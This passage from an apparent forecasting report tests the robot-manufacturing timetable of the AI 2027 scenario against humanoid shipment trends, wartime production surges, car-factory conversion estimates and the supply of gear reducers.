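The first row uses the 508 percent growth in CGTN's *IDC report* (2026). The last row, the most recent, uses two counts by Counterpoint Research. The first is just over 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 11,000 a quarter, and the second is 16,000 in the third quarter, from ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). The midpoints of those periods are four and a half months apart, and growth of 45 percent in that time means a doubling roughly every 8 months.

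Even the eight-month doubling time depends heavily on one company. UBTech supplied about 2,700 of the extra 5,000 robots in the third quarter. If its sales had stayed level, the doubling time would have been about 16 months, close to what Smart Analytics Global's counts imply for the previous half-year. Eight months fairly summarizes Counterpoint's data, but one weak quarter would change it.

The next table turns these speeds into dates. The humanoid rows start from the run rate of 64,000 in August 2026, and the last row starts from the 600,000 industrial robots of 2025.

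| Doubling time | Where it comes from | A million a month | Five million a month | A billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Humanoids, 2022–2025 (Denain and Rivière) | mid-2030 | mid-2031 | mid-2033 |
| 8 months | Humanoids during 2026 (Counterpoint) | late 2031 | early 2033 | late 2035 |
| 10 months | Four-legged robots, 2022–2025 (Denain and Rivière) | late 2032 | late 2034 | early 2038 |
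| 98 months | Robotic arms, 2022–2025 (Denain and Rivière) | about 2060 | about 2079 | after 2100 |

Denain and Rivière consider the trend for four-legged robots more reliable than the one for humanoids because four-legged robots have an established market in inspection and security. But the counts behind that trend are uncertain. Smart Analytics Global's *Humanoid and Quadruped Robot Shipments to Grow 73% CAGR Through 2030* puts humanoids and four-legged robots together at nearly 53,000 in 2025. Subtracting the firm's own humanoid count leaves about 33,000 four-legged robots, compared with Denain and Rivière's 81,000.

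The 35-year wait for robot arms is a weak forecast too, because it extrapolates from a few years of flat demand. Installations grew by 11 percent in 2025, and at that rate arms would take 29 years to reach a million a month. If world output grew by 34.6 percent a year, as China's official figure did in the year to August 2026, it would take about ten years. Growth has resumed after a long plateau before. Makers already built arms in large numbers in the 1990s, and China's industrial expansion set off a second wave of growth in the 2010s.

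### Why a trend from a tiny base misleads

Unitree sold 5 humanoids in 2023, 410 in 2024 and 5,217 in 2025. Its annual sales doubled about every two months between 2023 and 2024, and a little over every three months between 2024 and 2025. It is on course to sell about 15,400 in 2026, which is a doubling every 7.7 months. If growth had continued at the 2024–2025 rate, Unitree would have sold 66,000 humanoids in 2026, 845,000 in 2027 and nearly 11 million in 2028, almost matching the AI 2027 rate on its own.

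Errors in small counts also have a large effect on the estimated doubling time. With 18,000 shipments in 2025, the lowest estimate for 2024 (about 1,000) gives a doubling time of 2.9 months, and the highest (about 3,000) gives 4.6 months. Shipments would reach a million a month in autumn 2027 at the faster rate and in early 2029 at the slower one.

The last doubling before the AI 2027 rate would add 6 million robots a year, 94 times what the world's humanoid makers now build. On a steady trend, it would have to take the same number of months as the doubling from 32,000 to 64,000 a year. The robots would also need different buyers, because research labs and theme parks can't absorb millions of them.

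Denain and Rivière think growth could stay fast once robots become more useful, because companies could then invest in highly automated lines and efficient supply chains. Few have done so yet, since today's demand doesn't require it. Their extension of the 2022–2025 trend to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids, but they call this calculation naive and much more speculative than the same exercise for other robots. It would take twelve more doublings in six years. Their extrapolations for the other types also need care. They project 24 million four-legged robots in 2031, but 81,000 robots doubling every 10 months would reach only about 12 million.

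Forecasts made from a tiny base can also be far too low. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) forecast 38,000 shipments for 2030, but Counterpoint counted more than that in the first nine months of 2026.

### What forecasters expect for 2030

Market researchers now expect more than ten times as many humanoids in 2030 as Omdia forecast, but still far fewer than a million a month. The table compares their forecasts with the two humanoid trends. The last column gives the doubling time needed to reach each figure from the late-2026 run rate.

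| Forecast or trend | Humanoids in 2030 | Doubling time from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 500,000 | 16 months |
| IDC, April 2026 | over 510,000 | 16 months |
| IDC, raised later in 2026 | over 750,000 | 13 months |
| Trend of 8 months | about 3.6 million | 8 months |
| Trend of 6 months | about 14 million | 6 months |

The forecasters evidently expect growth to slow to around half its present speed. If growth continued at that slower speed after 2030, humanoid output would reach a million a month in late 2034 on IDC's higher figure, or in 2036 on the Smart Analytics Global figure that TechRepublic reports.

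These firms have repeatedly had to raise their forecasts. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) assumed growth of nearly 95 percent a year, which would have put 2026 at about 35,000 robots. Makers had passed that number by September. Morgan Stanley doubled its January forecast of 14,000 sales in China for 2026 and then raised it again, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange page. In January 2026, Counterpoint Research expected cumulative installations to exceed 100,000 by 2027. If shipments stay at 16,000 a quarter, their cumulative total will reach 100,000 by about the middle of 2027.

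The forecasting site Metaculus, where the public estimates probabilities and dates, released a series of robotics questions with Denain and Rivière's report. Several of the questions listed in October 2026 bear on whether fast growth could last, though none covered yearly humanoid output. Forecasters expected commercially available robots to assemble IKEA furniture on their own by November 2029 and a personal computer by February 2030, and general-purpose robots to build a small house by August 2032. At most a few dozen people had answered each question.

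Those dates fit badly with the 8-month trend. On that trend, makers would be selling about 1.9 million humanoids a year in November 2029, just as robots were first able to assemble a flat-pack wardrobe. Shops, warehouses and factories with simple jobs could buy that many less skilled machines. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* reports that Counterpoint expects service and industrial work to overtake entertainment and research as the main source of demand over the next five years. Output could keep up with the trend only if such customers arrived sooner or in very large numbers.

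By contrast, forecasters answering an older Metaculus question, *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), estimated in October 2025 that companies would sell 3.47 million humanoids for household tasks before 2031. The forecasts by IDC and Smart Analytics Global imply 1.1 to 1.5 million humanoids of every kind by then, if growth is steady. Some people who forecast as a hobby therefore expect far more than the market researchers. The household estimate deserves little weight, though, because it came from 23 people, and a year earlier the middle half of the Metaculus forecasts ran from 1.6 million to 11.3 million.

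Output of one to two million humanoids in 2030 seems a reasonable central guess. The trackers' forecasts have so far been too low, and continuing the 8-month trend would require customers that don't yet exist.

Long-range forecasts can require slower growth than their totals suggest. Bank of America projects 3 billion humanoids by 2060. Fortune (2026) set that figure beside the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that Elon Musk's vision of household robots is "pure fantasy thinking". If each robot lasted ten years, keeping 3 billion in service would take 300 million new ones a year. That is 12.2 doublings from the present run rate, or one every 33 months over 34 years. A sceptical estimate in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. If those years began now, reaching a billion would require production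 to double roughly every 9 to 18 months. That range overlaps with both the 2026 trend and the market forecasts. The estimate differs from *AI 2027* largely on speed in the first year or two.

### The scenario's own dates

In the *AI 2027* ending where the company races on, the zones are operating by mid-2028 and make a million robots a month by the end of that year. On the 8-month doubling trend, ordinary makers would double their output 2.8 more times before the zones opened, reaching about 450,000 humanoids a year. Going from there to 12 million a year in six months would take 4.7 doublings, or one every five to six weeks.

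Changing the starting point doesn't make the target much easier to reach. Denain and Rivière assume a more cautious path, with output of about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, doubling every 9 months. That path would shorten the required doubling time to five weeks. Adding the 750,000 industrial robots that the IFR's forecast implies for 2028 would lengthen it to just under eight weeks.

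A single plant can increase output that fast for a while, as Tesla reportedly did with Optimus in mid-2026, starting from a few dozen robots a week. A whole industry starting from 450,000 a year could do the same only if the production lines already existed.

The zones' own growth can't fill the gap. The AI Futures Project estimates that the zones would double in about a year if they were truly autonomous, and faster because they can trade with the human economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland support the one-year figure with rough arithmetic about a car plant. The Empire State Building weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, Tesla's Shanghai plant would weigh about 590,000 tons. It makes some 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so it produces its own weight in cars in under five months. The comparison leaves out the steel mills, parts makers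 and machine-tool builders behind the plant, and a ton of car is probably easier to make than a ton of factory equipment, so a year could easily be too short for the whole chain to double.

Even if the figure is right, with one-year doublings output would grow from 450,000 humanoids a year in mid-2028 to only about 640,000 by December, and would not reach 12 million a year, or a million a month, until 2033. To reach that rate by December 2028, trade would have to cut the doubling time about ninefold. The authors don't give a number for the effect of trade, but Kokotajlo and Lifland put economic growth in their story at about 1.5 orders of magnitude above today's. If today's economy doubles every 20 years, theirs would double every seven or eight months. At that speed, humanoid output would reach a million a month around mid-2031.

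So the scenario depends on a one-time conversion of existing industry, which adds capacity all at once and has no doubling time. *AI 2027* is open about this, and its arithmetic is clearest in the other ending, where the company slows down to make its AI safer. There the AI Futures Project notes that the United States builds about a million cars a month, and estimates that converting 10 percent of the car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. The fictional company is worth $10 trillion by then, so it can buy the plants with a fraction of a percent of its shares. It starts in February 2028 and is projected to make a million robots a month by mid-year, counting autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly equipment. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in a footnote that this is faster than any past conversion of assembly lines.

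The tenfold gap between 100,000 and a million is the weak point of that passage. Closing it by mid-year would take 3.3 doublings in under five months, again about one every six weeks, unless the company converts far more than a tenth of the plants. In the race ending, humanoid and industrial robot makers following their present trends would supply about 126,000 robots a month by the end of 2028. Converted car plants in the zones would have to make the other 870,000. If each plant made one robot for every car it used to make, this would require converting the equivalent of nearly nine-tenths of American car production, though each country would have to convert less because China has zones too.

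Speed is the greater difficulty. If zones began converting plants in July 2028 and matched the pace of Tesla's Fremont conversion, which took five and a half months, they would finish their first few robots in December.

After the conversion, the one-year doubling time would matter again. Starting from a million robots a month at the end of 2028, production would reach five million a month in spring 2031 and a billion a year in 2035. The story moves faster, with robots filling the zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030, so it seems to rely on the shorter doubling times that the authors think superintelligent designers could eventually reach.

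A later start would make the conversion smaller, by an amount that depends on the trend. Suppose the zones opened in mid-2030 and had a year to reach a million robots a month. If humanoid output had kept doubling every 8 months, ordinary makers would already be building 300,000 a month, and the zones would need fewer than two more doublings, at about the same pace as before. On IDC's higher forecast, ordinary makers would be building about 62,000 a month, and the zones would need four doublings, one every three months. At 1.5 million a year (125,000 a month), the middle of the central guess, they would need three, one every four months.

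## How fast factories have scaled up in earlier emergencies

The *AI 2027* timetable requires robot output to double every five to six weeks in the second half of 2028. The closest precedents come from wars, when governments bought as much as factories could make and often paid for the factories too. These wartime cases indicate how fast people can scale up production under urgent demand without help from advanced AI.

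### Output before and after a shock

Denain and Rivière collected cases in which makers of complex physical goods faced a demand shock, a sudden and very large rise in demand. For each case, they compared yearly output growth before and after the shock. A multiplier of 2 means output doubled in a year. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Doubling time after | Speed-up |
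|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months | 1.7 |

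Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock multiplies yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases, which range from Soviet tanks to American fighters. They exclude rubber, which started from almost nothing, and drones, whose multiplier was lower.

The drone row's multiplier of 1.32, or 32 percent annual growth, seems too low for first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera. Their makers went from small workshops to more than 2 million drones a year, which must have taken faster growth. The multiplier is close to the long-run trend for drones of all kinds (about 1.29), so the row may describe a much broader market than war drones.

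Artillery shells are the only case where the buyers were not at war. Although a shell is far simpler than a robot, American and European shell output took about 16 months to double.

### The American records

Three of the six rows can be checked against production statistics from the time. The fighter counts come from the Army Air Forces' *Aircraft and Equipment*, which records planes that the American services accepted from factories. The tank counts include self-propelled guns and come from *U.S. arms production*, a page on a hobby site about the war's weapons. The rubber column, from the polymer science site pslc.ws, gives tons of GR-S, the main type of synthetic rubber. Brackets show each figure as a multiple of the previous year's.

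| Year | Fighters | Tanks | Synthetic rubber (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1,689 | 331 | |
| 1941 | 4,421 (2.6) | 4,052 (12.2) | |
| 1942 | 10,780 (2.4) | 24,997 (6.2) | 3,721 |
| 1943 | 24,005 (2.2) | 29,497 (1.2) | 182,259 (49) |
| 1944 | 38,895 (1.6) | 17,565 (0.6) | 670,268 (3.7) |

Fighter output grew an average of 2.4-fold a year between 1940 and 1943, and less if 1944 is included. Denain and Rivière's table gives 2.8-fold, but output never grew that much in a year. The table has no dates, so the figure may start from an earlier year with a smaller base. Using 2.4 instead of 2.8 lowers the speed-up for fighters from 2.2 to 1.9.

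After Pearl Harbor, growth was slower still. The services accepted 698 fighters in December 1941 and 3,534 in the peak month, March 1944, so monthly acceptances doubled about once a year. By that spring the United States was building more aircraft than it could use and had started to cut back, according to *World War II*, a history page on the defence site GlobalSecurity, so the 1944 slowdown doesn't show a limit on supply.

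The tank figure matches exactly, since growth from 331 tanks in 1940 to 29,497 in 1943 gives an average multiplier of 4.47 a year. But that average combines a twelvefold rise, a sixfold rise and a year with little growth. The official Army statistics for 1942 and 1943 agree with these totals to within a few hundred tanks. *Procurement* (Crawford and Cook, 1952), which is part of those statistics, attributes the general slowdown of 1943 to shortages of manpower, materials and plant.

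Output grew much faster at single factories than across the industry. Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, delivered 24 B-24s in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. Like Unitree's early sales, its output started from almost nothing.

The American synthetic rubber program in World War II shows how making the inputs can delay a scale-up. After Japan cut off almost all US supplies of natural rubber in early 1942, the government paid for 51 synthetic rubber plants at a cost of about $700 million, according to *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026). About half of the investment went into making butadiene, a gas that the process needs. *When Rubber Was the Critical Imported Good* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes Field as saying that the first butadiene plant was not complete until April 1943, sixteen months after Pearl Harbor, and that the three largest petroleum-based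 plants started only in 1944. Those three never reached their rated capacity, while the large alcohol-based plants far exceeded theirs.

Even then, manufacturers had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber in almost every product. Field calculates that the country would have run out of natural rubber if the war had continued into 1946.

### From wartime growth to humanoids in 2030

To apply these cases to robots, Denain and Rivière multiply each type's current production growth rate by 1.4 to 2.2. Production of four-legged robots, which now doubles every 10 months, would then double every 5 to 8 months. Production of mature types such as arms and drones would double every 10 to 16 months.

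Their humanoid scenario applies a shock at the end of 2027 to their cautious path, with 200,000 robots a year and a nine-month doubling time. That doubling time is a yearly multiplier of 2.52, so three years of faster growth give:

200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million a year

200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ ≈ 34 million a year

Denain and Rivière round this to 10–30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The AI 2027 rate of 12 million is near the bottom of that range.

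The starting point of 200,000 is reasonable, since at the eight-month doubling time of 2026, the present run rate of 64,000 a year would reach about 256,000 by the end of 2027. The multiplication is weaker, because it assumes that a shock speeds up an industry that is already growing very fast by as much as it speeds up a slow one. The next table starts from the same 200,000 but applies the wartime growth rates directly.

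| Growth from the end of 2027 | Yearly multiplier | Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| As for artillery shells | 1.7 | 1 million |
| As for Soviet tanks | 1.91 | 1.4 million |
| As for US fighters, 1940–1943 | 2.4 | 2.8 million |
| Nine-month trend, no shock | 2.52 | 3.2 million |
| As for US tanks, 1940–1943 | 4.47 | 18 million |
| Trend times 1.4 to 2.2 | 3.5 to 5.5 | 9 to 34 million |

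Output of shells, Soviet tanks and American fighters grew more slowly in wartime than humanoid output is expected to grow without any emergency. The multiplied range therefore rests mainly on American tanks, the only case where already fast growth sped up a lot. But American tank output started from 331 a year and almost stopped growing at about 25,000. An industry making 200,000 humanoids would already be past that early phase of easy growth.

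The top of the range also needs output to grow 5.5-fold a year for three years, faster than any average in Denain and Rivière's list. Ten million a year by the end of 2030 looks closer to an upper bound than a lower one. Denain and Rivière also reach a lower estimate after allowing for the time it takes to build factories and obtain parts, and they consider 5 to 10 million plausible.

Comparisons with wartime production could mislead in either direction. Robots that could do most manual work might attract far more money than any weapons programme, which would justify a faster increase in production. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change products, and companies in a commercial boom would not have that power.

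### Growth without an emergency

Four-legged robots are a useful peacetime comparison because they are similar to humanoids and have an established market. Denain and Rivière count 81,000 robots in 2025. Their ten-month doubling time implies about 6,700 in 2022, 15,000 in 2023 and 35,000 in 2024. These earlier figures come from a fitted trend, so the real yearly totals will have been less regular.

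That is growth of 2.3 times a year, about the rate for American fighter production during the war. Chinese makers did this by cutting prices to more than 90 percent below those of Boston Dynamics, and no government ordered anyone to buy. Normal business can apparently match wartime growth while production is small. If the 2025 total were nearer the 33,000 implied by Smart Analytics Global's counts, growth from the same starting point would have been only 1.7 times a year.

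Peacetime growth has been slower for larger products. Todd writes in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that Tesla's car production more than doubled in many individual years and that many large companies have sustained growth of about 30 percent a year, but he gives no source for either claim. From the current production rate, humanoid makers would need seven and a half years of annual doubling to reach a million robots a month, or twenty years of 30 percent annual growth.

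### Could car factories make a billion robots?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has a much larger number in mind. He estimates that converted car factories could make about a billion humanoids a year, perhaps in under five years. His argument goes by weight:

1. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kg each, that is 135 billion kg of finished product.
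2. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kg, so the same weight would make 1.7 billion robots.
3. Factories would lose some capacity in the switch. At 50 percent conversion efficiency, they would make about 840 million robots, which Todd rounds to a billion.

On this estimate, a car plant would make about nine robots in place of each car. Readers on the forum LessWrong disputed this step in the discussion *Once robots can do physical jobs*. They argued that a humanoid has more motors and joints than a car, so each kilogram takes more machine time, and that it needs lighter materials and better components because it has to balance. One reader suggested counting each kilogram of robot as twice the work of a kilogram of car. Todd accepted the factor of two and said he should have included it, but he thought it unlikely to change an estimate meant only to the nearest power of ten. He added that robots'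 parts are lighter, which apparently makes them easier to handle, and that many robots may not be humanoid.

With that correction, the total falls to about 420 million, which may still be too high. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid plant makes about 0.09 robots per square foot of floor a year, compared with about 0.1 cars in a car plant. By floor space, a converted plant would make roughly one robot for each car it used to make, and all the car factories in the world would make about 80 million robots a year. Their estimate relies on Agility's target for RoboFab, which they cut by 40 percent because they thought it slightly overstated. The plant's actual output is far below that, so the floor-space figure is uncertain too. Still, two reasonable methods differ about tenfold, so the true figure could easily be a hundred million instead of Todd's billion.

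People would also still want cars, and would pay more for them as factories stopped making them. Todd replied that converting half the car plants would still give half a billion robots a year. This objection matters much less for a million robots a month than for a billion a year. On Todd's original figures, making 12 million robots a year would take 1.4 percent of the world's car capacity. If each robot took as much capacity as a car, it would take about 13 percent, and drivers would notice the shortage but could live with it.

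Upkeep affects the estimate by changing how many robots buyers would want. Todd expects a thousandfold increase in production to cut the price of a humanoid from $100,000 to about $10,000, because costs in many industries fall by around 20 percent with each doubling of production. If the robot works around the clock for three years, the hardware costs about 40 cents an hour, and at that price he thinks buyers would want about a billion robots a year. A reader with factory experience objected that factories have to bring in technicians, often by plane and at great expense, to fix broken motors and sensors. Todd replied that repair shops would be common once robots were.

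Another reader calculated that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, against 45,000 for the average American driver, and so would need 22 times the upkeep. If ordinary upkeep is a tenth of the purchase price a year, as Todd had guessed, a robot used that much would cost 220 percent of its price each year to maintain. Todd conceded that his estimate of the hardware cost could be too low by a factor of two. In his article, he allows a third of the price a year for maintenance.

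Neither figure would deter buyers in rich countries. At 220 percent a year, a $10,000 robot would cost only about $2.90 an hour for hardware and upkeep, if it worked as well as a person. The greater effect would be on production. If makers built 12 million robots a year and each lasted three years, 36 million would be in service, and maintaining them at Todd's rate would cost as much each year as building the new ones. To the extent that this money went on replacement parts, suppliers would have to expand well beyond what the new robots alone would require.

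The weight calculation also gives only the size of the converted industry, so Todd takes the timing from the Second World War, when car companies switched to planes and tanks within a few years. A reader of his article argued that robots are much more complex than cars because they need precise assembly and whole-body calibration, and that going from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. The reader assumed 240 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, per robot, but Denain and Rivière count 20 to 40 joint gearboxes in a typical humanoid. The reader's comparison of humanoids with surgical robots and chip-making equipment is therefore probably too pessimistic for simple models.

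Tesla's Fremont plant supports a weaker version of his point, since Elon Musk expects reaching full output to take at least twice as long as the conversion did. Todd asked readers who knew manufacturing how feasible the conversion would be.

### Tenfold growth every year

In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo guessed how fast humanoid robot production could grow without superintelligence if governments saw the robots as the key to winning a war. From a quick look at the figures, he thought combat aircraft production had grown tenfold in one or two years and then roughly doubled each year. He thought this suggested tenfold growth a year for humanoids "for a couple years", and asked whether output might go from 10,000 a year to a billion a year in five years.

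Those two statements are inconsistent. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes five straight years of tenfold growth. The pattern he described for aircraft, tenfold growth over 18 months and then doubling every year, would raise output about 113-fold in five years, to 1.1 million robots a year.

The aircraft records show slightly less growth than he described. Production of combat aircraft (fighters and bombers) rose from 2,883 in 1940 to 23,414 in 1942 and 73,903 in 1944. It grew tenfold in a little over two years and 26-fold in four.

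Todd replied that he roughly agreed about the human-only case, since early profit margins of 90 to 99 percent would give companies a huge incentive to expand. But he called five years of tenfold growth a lot, and noted that the war economy hadn't quite achieved it. He also thought incentives and coordination were probably stronger in the war than they would be in a commercial boom.

Tank production grew more than tenfold in 1941, but only in that one year and from a base of 331 tanks. Over three years it grew 89-fold, whereas tenfold growth each year would have meant a 1,000-fold increase.

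Starting from the present run rate of 64,000 humanoids, tenfold annual growth would bring the world to a million robots a month at about the end of 2028, without superintelligence. Growth at the pace Kokotajlo describes for the aircraft industry would bring it to about 7 million robots a year in late 2031, which is 60 percent of the AI 2027 rate. Even this is an optimistic reading of the wartime record. It assumes that governments start their emergency effort immediately and that the robots are good enough that people want millions of them.

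Kokotajlo doubted that switching from cars to humanoids would be much harder than switching from cars to planes had been. He pointed out that cars and humanoids both need batteries, motors and sensors, that neither needs a clean room, and that Tesla was already making the change. Another reader thought modern robot factories might be a bigger step up in complexity than wartime aircraft plants were. Musk has described Optimus as the hardest product Tesla has tried to scale, which supports the second view, though some of that difficulty may come from Tesla's choice of an unusually complicated hand.

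### What wartime command adds

A wartime government can remove the risk that normally makes a manufacturer hesitate. The Army often used contracts that repaid a company's costs and added a fixed fee, so a firm could accept a huge order for a product it had never made without risking ruin. Crawford and Cook report that such contracts made up 47 percent of the value of all Army supply contracts of $10 million or more between June 1940 and December 1944.

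Government command of industry worked best in 1942, when the value of Army deliveries rose to $18.5 billion from $4.9 billion in 1941. In the fastest quarter deliveries grew by 52 percent, a pace that would double them about every five months. The scenario's zones would have roughly a quarter of that time for each doubling. By 1944 annual growth had slowed to 13 percent.

Command can also fail through bad judgement at the top, as it did in the rubber programme. Field blames much of the delay on Jesse Jones, who controlled federal lending. In February 1941 Jones cancelled a synthetic rubber plan because he didn't want to spend public money on expensive plants. A month later he partly reversed himself and paid for small demonstration plants, but not for any butadiene. Field calculates that buying and storing enough natural rubber before the war would have cost about $780 million, compared with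 more than $2 billion to build and run the synthetic plants. A government that expected to need millions of robots might likewise do better to stockpile scarce parts early.

The surge of 1942 also followed a long preparation. From June 1938, Congress paid for "educational orders", which gave manufacturers practice in making military goods, and in June 1940 it voted money to speed up production. Deliveries had been rising rapidly for 18 months before the United States entered the war. The race ending of *AI 2027* allows the zones about six months.

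## Factories and parts needed for a million humanoids a month

Making twelve million humanoid robots a year would take assembly halls, people to run them and suppliers who could keep up. The halls look like the easier part, because each robot contains dozens of precision parts that few companies make, and a shortage of those parts could delay production. American synthetic rubber ran late in the Second World War for a similar reason, mainly because the plants making butadiene, one of its ingredients, were late.

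### Floor space, building time and staff

At the 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year that Denain and Rivière derive from Agility's target for RoboFab, the AI 2027 rate would need:

12 million ÷ 0.09 ≈ 133 million square feet

They count 110 million square feet as about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, so the AI 2027 rate would take about 24. RoboFab has been making 150 to 500 robots a year. Even at 500 a year per factory of its size, the zones would need 1.7 billion square feet. But RoboFab is nearly idle, so its current output is a poor guide to how much a full factory can make.

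| Route to a new plant | Time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New building in China, at best | 6–9 months | Tesla Shanghai: 8 months from groundbreaking to trial production |
| New building in China, usually | 10–12 months | |
| New building in most Western countries | 2 years or more | |
| Refitting an American car plant | 6–10 months | Ford's Louisville plant: 8–10 months to switch to electric vehicles |

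Besides constructing the building, engineers have to install and test precision equipment, develop the production process and train the workers. Tesla's Fremont conversion was slightly quicker than the range for refits, but only when measured to the first robots. If the zones in *AI 2027* opened in July 2028 and matched the best Chinese times, their first new plants would start trial production between January and April 2029. In the scenario, the zones are already making a million robots a month by then.

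Staffing looks manageable. A Tesla-scale plant takes about 2,000 people to build, so 24 of them would take 48,000. Denain and Rivière expect the finished plants to need between one and three times as many operators as builders, or 48,000 to 144,000 people. But RoboFab plans for 500 staff in 70,000 square feet, which would mean about 950,000 people at the AI 2027 rate. A large plant should need fewer people per robot than a small one, and even 950,000 would be only 7 percent of American manufacturing employment. Most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, so workers could be trained while the plants are being built.

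### What a reducer does

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, or torque. A robot's knee has to turn slowly and forcefully, and the reducer is the gearbox that makes the change. With a 100-to-1 reducer, a motor running at 3,000 turns a minute moves the joint at 30 turns a minute, with up to 100 times the torque, minus what friction takes. Robots use three main types:

- Planetary gearboxes have a central gear that drives several smaller gears around the inside of a toothed ring. They go into load-bearing joints such as the thighs.
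- Cycloidal reducers, including a version called RV, have a disc that rolls off-centre inside a ring of pins. They are common in elbows.
- Strain wave gears, also called harmonic reducers, have a thin metal gear that bends as the motor turns, so that its teeth creep around a rigid ring. They are compact enough for wrists and fingers.

Denain and Rivière estimated how many humanoids the present supply of parts would support by dividing world output of each part by the number used in a fairly simple humanoid. The number of strain wave gears per robot below is calculated from their other two figures.

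| Reducer | World output a year | Per humanoid | Humanoids a year at most | Growth needed for 12 million | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 | 24-fold | 4.6 |
| Cycloidal | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 | 24-fold | 4.6 |
| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 | 1 million | 12-fold | 3.6 |

If every reducer went into a humanoid, the world could make about 500,000 humanoids a year. Humanoid output would have to double 7.6 times to reach the AI 2027 rate, three more doublings than reducer output needs. But if humanoid output kept doubling every eight months and reducer output stayed flat, humanoids would use the entire reducer supply by August 2028.

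In practice, humanoids can't have the whole supply of reducers (gearboxes), because industrial robots need them too. The world's factories install about 600,000 industrial robots a year, and CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists six or seven servo motors in each. If each motor has its own reducer, these robots already use around 4 million reducers a year.

Denain and Rivière's figure of 12 million strain wave gears also looks high. Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems, the long-time leader, will have capacity for 3.47 million in 2026, according to a broker's note on the Chinese financial site 中财网. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) puts Chinese shipments for robots at 1.4 million in 2025. Together that is about 4.9 million, well under half their total, which may include other makers and gears for other machines. But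 if 4.9 million is closer to the truth, strain wave gears would cap humanoids at about 400,000 a year, and making 12 million robots a year would take nearly five doublings of gear production instead of 3.6.

### How many reducers each robot needs

No two humanoids have the same parts list, which is one reason CSET says parts demand is nearly impossible to estimate. One broker's note on 中财网 assumes 10 strain wave gears per humanoid, and another on the same site assumes 14 to 26. The German parts maker Schaeffler counts 25 to 30 actuators (powered joints) of all kinds in an average humanoid, according to 森脇 (2026), *シェフラー、ヒューマノイドロボット用遊星ギアアクチュエーター初公開へ…CES 2026*. Denain and Rivière's simple robot has 22 reducers.

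Dexterous hands would greatly increase the number of reducers needed. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 more in its hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Denain and Rivière estimate roughly 50 in each hand. If each actuator had a reducer, Optimus would need between 3.5 and nearly 6 times as many as Denain and Rivière's simple robot. Reducer makers would then have to double their output about two more times, which would use up most of their lead over the assemblers. Finger reducers are also much smaller than the others, so existing lines may not be able to make them.

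Many jobs don't need such hands. Denain and Rivière expect the first large orders to come from logistics, warehousing and light manufacturing, and point out that Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers. Simpler hands are also getting cheaper. Global Times' *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (2026) reports that high-end hands that cost tens of thousands of yuan a few years ago now sell for around 10,000 yuan ($1,490).

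The zones could also build fewer humanoids and more industrial arms. Twelve million arms with six or seven reducers each would take 72 to 84 million reducers, while the same number of simple humanoids would take 264 million. World output of all three types of reducer is 17 million on Denain and Rivière's figures, so it would have to double a little over two times to supply the arms. This assumes that designers could swap one type of reducer for another, which they can only partly do.

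### What reducer makers plan

In late 2024 Leaderdrive, China's largest maker of strain wave gears, raised money for a plant that would add 1 million gears and 200,000 complete actuators a year. The plant was due at the end of 2026 but is now due at the end of 2028, according to *宇树自研减速器，绿的谐波开始准备“Plan B”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

The delay doesn't mean orders are weak, since Leaderdrive sold 425,000 gears in 2025, up 72.5 percent, according to 中财网. But it used only 68 percent of its capacity that year, and robot designs are changing fast. 虎嗅网 argues that switching quickly between models now matters more than volume. Large customers such as Unitree are also developing their own joints, and some have switched back and forth between making reducers and buying them.

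Laifual, the second-largest Chinese maker, has less spare capacity. It shipped 239,500 strain wave gears in the first half of 2026, up 112 percent, and ran at 95 percent of capacity. Its cost per gear fell from 482 yuan to 351. According to Laifual's share-offering announcement of June 2026, its design capacity rose from 13,400 gears a month in January 2023 to 39,600 in December 2025. Capacity therefore doubled about every 22 months.

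| Company | Recent capacity or sales | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic Drive Systems, Japan | Capacity of 3.47 million in 2026 | Cautious expansion, in the broker's view |
| Leaderdrive, China | Capacity of 640,000 in 2025 | 1 million more by the end of 2028 |
| Laifual, China | Capacity of about 475,000 a year at the end of 2025 | 800,000 a year |
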